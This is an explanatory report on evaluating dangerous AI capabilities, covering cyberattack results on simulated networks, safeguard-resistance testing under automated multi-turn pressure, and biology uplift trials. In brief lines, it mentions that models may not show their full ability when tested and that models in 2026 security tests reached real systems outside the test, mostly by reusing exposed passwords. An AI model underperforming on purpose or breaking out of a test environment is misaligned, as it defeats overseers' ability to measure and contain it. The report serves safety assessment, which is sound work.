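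Another cause is opposition from people who try to trick the system. A scientist who uses AI for research faces none, but a company that puts an AI agent on the open web has to expect it. This can favour criminals. Someone who plans a fraud at home with an AI system works in much the same cooperative setting as the scientist, while the bank's AI system constantly has to deal with fraudsters. The advantage shrinks once the criminal sends an agent into a network whose owners are watching for it.

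The last cause is physical work. Toner notes that machines can already run some materials science experiments from start to finish, mixing powders or liquids and measuring the result. Other research depends on tinkering. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts that don't quite work, finds out why, and builds others. A model trained on every chemistry paper would still lack that experience.

### Whether the unevenness will last

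Some people expect these gaps to disappear once AI can automate AI research, because it could then do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that they may be right, but objects that they pay too little attention to which abilities arrive first and how long the others take. Toner thinks AI may keep improving yet remain bad at important things for a long time, which could make the transition more disruptive.

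Automated research would remove some of the four causes more slowly than others. An automated researcher also needs some way to tell whether a change has helped, so it will struggle to improve AI performance on tasks that are hard to check. Experiments on living cells take time, however clever the system that designs them. The gaps may not be permanent, because researchers can build simulations, better checks and robots. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported a new benchmark, based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI still struggled to learn from experience. That would be a more serious limit than clumsiness with a mouse, since people rely on experience to deal with whatever their training left out.

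METR found no field in which progress was clearly slowing down. Screen-based computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. If a horizon is 50 times shorter than the leading field's and doubles every four months, it takes about 23 months to reach the leading field's current level. The leading field will have improved further by then, so the unevenness will remain. But most harms require a fixed level of skill, so a gap of this size would delay them by about two years. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, a field with a horizon 50 times shorter would need more than nine years to reach the leading field's current level.

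People who expect unevenness to last and people who expect every gap to close can therefore agree about a particular danger. Both need to estimate when the weakest ability on the danger's threat path will be good enough.

### Which hazardous abilities to expect first

The causes of unevenness suggest a rough order, relative to a model's own average:

| Ability | What helps it grow | What holds it back | Likely position |
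|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a known software flaw into an attack | A computer can check success, and attempts are cheap | Very little | Ahead |
| Answering expert questions in biology | Much of the knowledge is in text, and many answers are checkable | New research has no answer key | Ahead |
| Deceiving one person by text | The whole exchange fits in text | Success with real people is slow to check | Near the average |
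| Working for weeks inside a defended network | Skill at programming carries over | Hidden information and defenders who react | Behind |
| Growing or handling a pathogen | Written instructions help | Physical skill and slow experiments | Behind |

The first row has the most support. In some of the tests behind Epoch AI's cyber index, a model succeeds if it crashes a program or reads a secret text, and a computer can run such a test thousands of times. The fourth row has some support from AISI, which found that models whose weights anyone can download lag further behind on simulated attacks with many steps than on short cyber tasks. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and it cannot tell whether the models lack hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

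An ability can be below a model's average and still be dangerous. Mythos Preview completed each of AISI's two simulated attacks on company networks in at least some attempts, although the networks had no active defenders. As the average rises, the lagging abilities improve too, and an assessor who remembers only that they lag may stop checking them.

Toner concludes that if AI abilities improve unevenly, the skills needed to protect computers or prepare for pandemics may lag unless somebody works on them deliberately. People could wait for better AI before using it for these purposes if all abilities improved together.

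People outside a company can make only rough predictions of this kind, because they rarely know what a model was trained on. Epoch AI would like to test whether models do equally well on unusual tasks, but it cannot be sure what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret. The developer knows what the training included, so if it has trained a model on thousands of exercises in repairing memory errors, it should expect the model to be good at exploiting such errors, whatever its general score.

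## Testing suspected strengths at full effort

A developer may suspect from a model's training that it has a dangerous strength, but has to test the model to find out. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that would help cause severe harm. Evaluators try to get the system's best performance, because a serious attacker would do the same.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the general design of such tests when only a few existed. One early test checked whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread to other computers and support themselves there. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and long-term planning. It proposes treating a model as highly dangerous, regardless of its average ability, if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming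 that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own.

The tests still use the same design, but they have become much harder. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute started in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window and now has them attack simulated company networks.

### How to build the test

The assessor bases the tasks on the threat path. If the harm is a break-in at a company, the assessor needs separate tasks for finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack and moving through the network, and another task that combines them. AISI tests single skills with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. To test the whole sequence, it built The Last Ones, a simulated network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would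 take a person an estimated 20 hours.

Specialists should write the tasks and decide what counts as success. In cybersecurity, a computer can often mark the answers, though it can make mistakes. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) that it had caught errors in one set of hacking challenges, where correct solutions had counted as failures. A plan for a laboratory experiment has no automatic check, so experts have to read it.

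The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the system's best performance. For Mythos's biology tests, Anthropic gave the model specialised tools, usually let it reason at length, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It also tested a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score any version achieved. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended testing throughout development for a similar reason, since final safety training can hide what the underlying model can do.

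The computing budget can matter as much as the prompts. Testers usually set it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a criminal could easily afford attempts that a tester had skipped to save money.

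More computing helps on only some tasks. AISI found that performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that on a set of medical tasks, the models gained nothing beyond the standard budget. Extra computing helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by running a program.

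Studies disagree somewhat about where the gains end. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute deeply worried about advanced AI, found that performance eventually levels off in every generation of models. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on simulated attacks, found no levelling off at the budgets it tried. The point where gains end probably depends on the task, so a tester should keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, or state the budget limit if the money runs out first.

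Each task also needs many attempts, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. The results then need to be compared with human performance. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its single-skill tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few experts have tried them, so the comparison is weakest for the longest tasks.

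Finally, testers should report the best result as well as the average. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level challenges, but solved 90.5% of the challenges at least once in five tries. The second figure matters more when the user is a criminal who needs a single success rather than a company that wants a reliable assistant.

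### Why a low score proves little

Passing a test shows that a system has an ability, at least under the test's conditions, but failing one shows much less. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a system's abilities but never an upper one. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. The model is long out of date, but the lesson about testing still applies. Shevlane and colleagues similarly note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks.

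Chance can hide an ability too. Suppose a model fails at a task 50 times in a row. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with this result is the one that would produce 50 straight failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

The true rate may be zero, but it could be as high as about 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has this chance of succeeding at least once:

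1 − (1 − 0.058)^100 = 0.997

Such an attacker needs an easy way to tell the good attempts from the bad ones. Hackers usually have one, because they can try an attack on a copy of the software and see whether it works, but there is no easy way to check a new laboratory procedure, since every check takes time, materials and skill.

More failures lower the possible danger only slowly:

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
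|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester would need 5,840 runs with no successes. At $10 a run, that would cost about $58,000 for one task.

Success rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, a model that preceded Mythos Preview, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, a tester who stopped after 50 would have had a 72% chance of seeing no successes.

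The calculation applies to repeated attempts at one task, not to single attempts at many different tasks. If GPT-5.5's chance of success had been 71.4% on every expert challenge, it would have solved 99.8% of them within five tries. It actually solved 90.5%, so some challenges were evidently much harder for it than others. Similarly, a model that fails once at each of 50 different tasks may have almost no chance at 49 of them and an even chance at the one an attacker needs.

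Models may also not always show their full ability when tested.

A failed test is still useful evidence about attackers who have fewer resources than the tester. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle measure the risk of misuse if testers can get more out of a model than attackers can. Testers can probably do this when the attacker is an amateur, especially if they have a version without safeguards, but they may not be able to when the attacker is a state. They also lose most of their advantage if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work.

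### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is present

Developers have distinguished tests that can "rule out" a danger from tests that can "rule in" one. Ruling out a danger requires a task that is easier than causing the harm and necessary for it. If a system given every advantage still cannot do the task, it presumably cannot cause the harm. Ruling in a danger requires a task about as hard as causing the harm. For example, a system that cannot break into an undefended practice network is unlikely to get into a well-guarded one, but one that can may still fail against a real security team.

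Uneven abilities make it harder to rule out a danger, because a system can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Barnett and Thiergart raise the related problem that dangerous abilities may appear before milder ones, or at the same time, without the warning that developers hope will give them time to prepare.

Even a failure at the right task can be misleading. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network that contained ordinary computers, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. A newer version of the same model completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

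Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has given the distinction less weight and put more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk. That is reasonable, since a single test can rarely settle the matter, but it makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic says its assessments of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments".

### What leading models achieved in cybersecurity

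Cybersecurity offers the best evidence about a dangerous strength, because a computer can check most of the results and several organisations have tested the same models. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. (Resilient Cyber gives a slightly lower figure, 68.6%, from a later comparison.)

The simulated networks are a harder test because a model has to combine many skills. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the institute's hardest network so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

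| Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos on The Last Ones could be luck. The Zero Energy result cannot be explained that way, because 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

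Models have also become good at finding flaws in real software. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in open-source and closed-source programs with little human guidance, and turned many of them into working attacks. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, after some companies had begun using the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers.

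Sceptics have a good counterexample in curl, a widely used piece of software that people and AI tools had already checked very thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. The startup AISLE also claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. Spending on the search for flaws also rose, so the rise in recorded flaws is weak evidence of a jump in ability.

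The evidence is stronger for exploiting flaws. Anthropic turned its work on Firefox into a test of 250 attempts against the browser without some of its usual protections. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, which could exploit only one flaw, and did so unreliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it remained well ahead when the testers removed those flaws.

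Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better without the two flaws than with them. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised them as the most promising but failed to exploit them, and had reason to explore the others only once the two were removed. A tester who had used only the original version would have underestimated Sonnet.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Mythos was far ahead of the trend in cyber ability at least partly because it was ahead in general ability too. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, the scores of the company's best models had begun to rise 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the earlier period from the later one.

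The general score has a wide margin of error, however, because most of the benchmarks behind it were too easy for Mythos. Anthropic notes that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could also change the result. Nobody could have predicted from such a score that a model would go from exploiting Firefox twice in several hundred attempts to doing so reliably.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a developer can't prevent a dangerous strength just by leaving the subject out of training, and outsiders who looked for a cyber training programme as a warning sign would have found none.

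Outsiders had expected rapid progress, but not this much. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had both beaten its estimates, were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded completely. This makes a faster trend more plausible, though these results are from one company on one network. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

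Some of the disagreement about Mythos arose because people tested different versions. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Testing a model only once, before its developer has finished improving it, is therefore risky even if the test is excellent.

### Similar knowledge, different behaviour

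AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. An ordinary criminal also has to get a model to cooperate. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models at three stages of chemical or biological misuse, labelled knowledge, defence and harm.

For knowledge, each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions. For defence, an automated attacker put increasing pressure on the model over five rounds of conversation in each of 298 scenarios, and another AI model graded how well it resisted. For harm, the researchers asked 200 open-ended questions and graded how usable the answers were, counting only cases where the model complied.

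Two older models, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3, show how far the stages can diverge:

| | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 is the average for the 12 models) | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Defence (out of 100) | 89.9 | 60.2 |
| Harm questions with no compliant answer | 14% | 1% |
| Severity of compliant answers (out of 100) | 73.9 | 74.3 |

A test of knowledge alone would have rated the two as equally dangerous. Defence scores differed similarly in a newer group, where GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.8 and 99.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also above average in knowledge, scored 73.3. But models that resisted well did not give milder answers when they did comply. The severity scores of all 12 models fell within nine points of one another.

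The comparison makes Claude Opus 4 look more resistant than the model itself may be. In 68% of its turns, the user received no reply, probably because a separate filter had blocked it, and the study counted each missing reply as a successful refusal. Counting only scenarios with at least one visible reply lowers its defence score to 72.8 and removes more than half of its lead over DeepSeek-V3. An attacker who bypassed the filter would have faced much less resistance.

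The absolute scores also call for caution. On a sample that three human experts also graded, the AI grader ranked the answers in a broadly similar order but scored them about 24 points higher for defence and about 18 points higher for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use the AI grader's scores only to rank models. Only 304 of the knowledge questions were specifically about hazards, and the rest tested ordinary science that an attacker might need first.

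FUSE measures how easily someone can misuse a model as its developer offers it, which depends on safeguards as well as ability. An assessor should distinguish safeguards from ability at each step of a threat path. A refusal may stop an attacker today, but unlike a gap in ability, it can disappear when somebody finds a new phrasing or removes the filter.

### Whether the tests are good enough

A common complaint is that the tests have become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark, in all ten attempts. Once several models get nearly everything right, evaluators cannot tell from their scores which is more dangerous. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why some people saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

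AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its older tests useful, though it knows this understates what they can do. Mythos Preview still solved the six longest tasks every time. When a model does this, the tests can't measure how much further its ability extends, but this casts no doubt on the ability itself.

Models can saturate a test while scoring well below 100%. ExploitGym, which collects 898 real software flaws, estimates that only 60% to 70% of them permit the kind of attack the test requires, so a model that succeeded on 60% might have almost nothing left to find. CyberGym requires a model to crash a program by using one particular flaw, though an attacker would not care which flaw worked. Mythos Preview managed this 83% of the time, but Epoch AI notes that leading models cause some kind of crash in more than 95% of cases.

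The more serious complaint is that the tests are unrealistic. The Last Ones has no security staff, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences. Zero Energy has stronger security, which addresses part of this criticism. But Thesis9 points out that nobody was watching that network either, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

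These conditions favour the model, but others work against it. A real attacker can step in when the model gets stuck, supply information it lacks, or choose an easier target. Many organisations are also poorly defended, so a model can do a lot of harm without beating a competent security team. Testing without safeguards doesn't reflect how most people use a model, but a developer has to know what the model could do without them to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

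Evidence from outside the laboratory supports both sides. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. However, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can obtain.

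So far, AI seems to be making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, and the attacks that the NCSC describes do not yet show the exceptional skills seen in tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if criminals could freely use the strongest models, which companies have restricted or safeguarded.

AISI plans to make its simulations more realistic by adding active defenders. More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a badly run test could itself cause harm, and during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the test. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

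## Testing whether the gaps prevent the harm

In the earlier five-step example, one weak step blocked most attempts until a person took it over. An assessor therefore also has to test whether people using the system still get stuck.

The best evidence on whether these gaps prevent harm comes from biology. Models are strong at the written part of the work, but people do much of the rest by hand in a laboratory.

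### Models that outscore virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, consists of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no others. With four statements, a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. Experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti's essay for METR (2026).

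The comparison does not show how well experts do under normal working conditions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have days to think about it and colleagues to consult.

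Models also do well at longer tasks on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that combines biology with programming, reports that leading models match or exceed experts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten succeeded with only the internet, about one in three would succeed with the model. CSIS cautions that writing a plan is not the same as producing a virus.

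### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how many in each group succeed. The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

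The 153 participants were laboratory novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. But they were closer to bright science students than to people picked at random. Half came from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test scored about one standard deviation above the general population.

The comparison group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and AI. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that might have blocked their questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. Because both groups had the internet, any difference between them would show what AI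 added.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and staff taught them only safety. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Each task had a measurable standard for success, and the judges did not know which group each sample came from. The main result was the share of each group that completed all three middle tasks, which together model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

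### What happened in the laboratory

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with AI. (Most of the success rates below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
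| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. But the interval for the core tasks is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

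Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but with so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

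After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for novices using mid-2025 models, if "large" means making success more than about two and a half times as likely.

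### How large an effect the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 1.282 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With the expected rates, n is about 72, and the trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other.

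But the internet group's actual success rate was only 6.6%, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

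### Other trials with people

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got roughly five out of six answers wrong. The ratio of those rounded figures is about 3.4, so the 4.16 probably comes from a model that adjusts for other differences. The 4.16-fold increase and the error rate are both correct, but the error rate is more useful for judging whether a novice could finish a project that needs many correct answers in a row.

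Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people were not making full use of the models' abilities. Assessors should therefore test a model alone to learn what it can do, but they have to test it together with a particular kind of person to learn what such people can do with it.

Most other trials have been small. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two laboratory studies from 2025 with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in favour of AI that was too weak to rely on. A trial with Claude Opus 4 reported that results were 2.53 times better with AI. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's planning trials contributed to its decision to put that model under stricter safeguards.

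Trained participants may gain more. In 2024, an Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Two years later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a planning trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. The later trial used much stronger models but still tested only planning. Nobody appears to have published a large laboratory trial with trained biologists, or one with models from 2026.

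### Why high scores and small effects can both be right

Some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination and recognising healthy cells by sight, are hard to learn from text, and a demonstration may teach them better. In the study by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

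Novices may also not know what to ask. A benchmark question states the problem clearly and supplies the relevant facts, but someone in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to tell the model. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Doing so may not have helped, since neither the number of photographs nor the amount of AI use predicted who would succeed at growing cells.

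Newer models still have trouble when nobody points out what matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and had them choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. Yet one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice usually could not.

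OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes the related criticism that many existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model can do well on these tests and still misread a blurred image from a novice's experiment.

The third explanation is that novices fail to recognise a wrong answer. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see why so few people with AI had assembled DNA. Of the 60 who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded, which made it look as though most had failed because of poor hands-on skill.

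But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. Choosing the materials was computer work, where one would expect a model to be useful, but the models often gave bad advice that the novices did not catch.

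If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better with their hands. Even with such a plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues have nevertheless shown that part of the gap was due to the models. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

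### Who or what could fill the gap

CSIS compares an attacker's existing skills and resources to a ladder with a gate at the top, where a harm becomes feasible. AI adds rungs. Its help may still leave a novice far below the gate, but a well-equipped laboratory may have needed only one more rung. A trial with novices doesn't test whether AI gives such a laboratory the help it needs.

For each gap, an assessor can ask whether a more skilled user would fill it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but hardly any of their participants had much experience, so the trial was a weak test of this.

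Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists had used Claude for biology research the company considered risky. The cases are not evidence that Claude made anyone more dangerous, but they show that trials with novices leave out some of the skilled users who matter.

A novice can also become more skilled. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge", or know-how that is hard to put into words, combines skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and conclude that inexperience is a weak defence.

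The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher or AI, a much better result than the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Basic skills seem easier to acquire than many people assumed, while combining them was harder. How much protection this difficulty gives depends on the skills required to cause a particular harm.

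Another AI model might also fill a gap. Participants in both large trials could compare answers from several companies' models, but the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study still did worse than the best models working alone. A second model does little for someone who cannot tell which of two answers is right. Replacing an old model with a better one helps more, because fewer of the answers are wrong.

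Specialised tools can take over some of the physical work. In one ABC-Bench test, one of OpenAI's 2025 models wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. The person making the request needs less skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations did not involve living cells. AutoDNA therefore shows how a gap could close for someone with access to such a laboratory, but it does not show that the gap has closed for novices.

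Other tools extend what experts can design. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used specialised AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and sixteen worked. The project depended on expert researchers and extensive laboratory testing, so it is better evidence of what a skilled team can gain than of what a beginner can.

Some developers withhold details of specialised biology tools to prevent misuse. This protects less if a general AI agent can rebuild a tool from public information. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test that the AI Security Institute built to check whether agents can do this. An assessor who lists a missing tool as a gap should check whether the system can build the tool itself.

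Finally, an attacker might pay a laboratory to do the practical work. The attacker's own clumsiness would then not matter, but laboratory staff might ask what the work was for. Suppliers can also be an obstacle. CSIS recommends that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen both customers and orders, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same. A model might help someone get around such checks, but an assessor should still rely on them more than on a user's lack of skill.

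### Two ways to misread the results

A high test score does not show that anyone would succeed in a laboratory, and the researchers behind the tests mostly make a narrower claim. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people could now get enough rare knowledge to attempt harmful misuse of biology, not that they would succeed. Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, points out in the METR essay that companies can no longer use these tests to help rule out danger, because models now beat experts on most of them.

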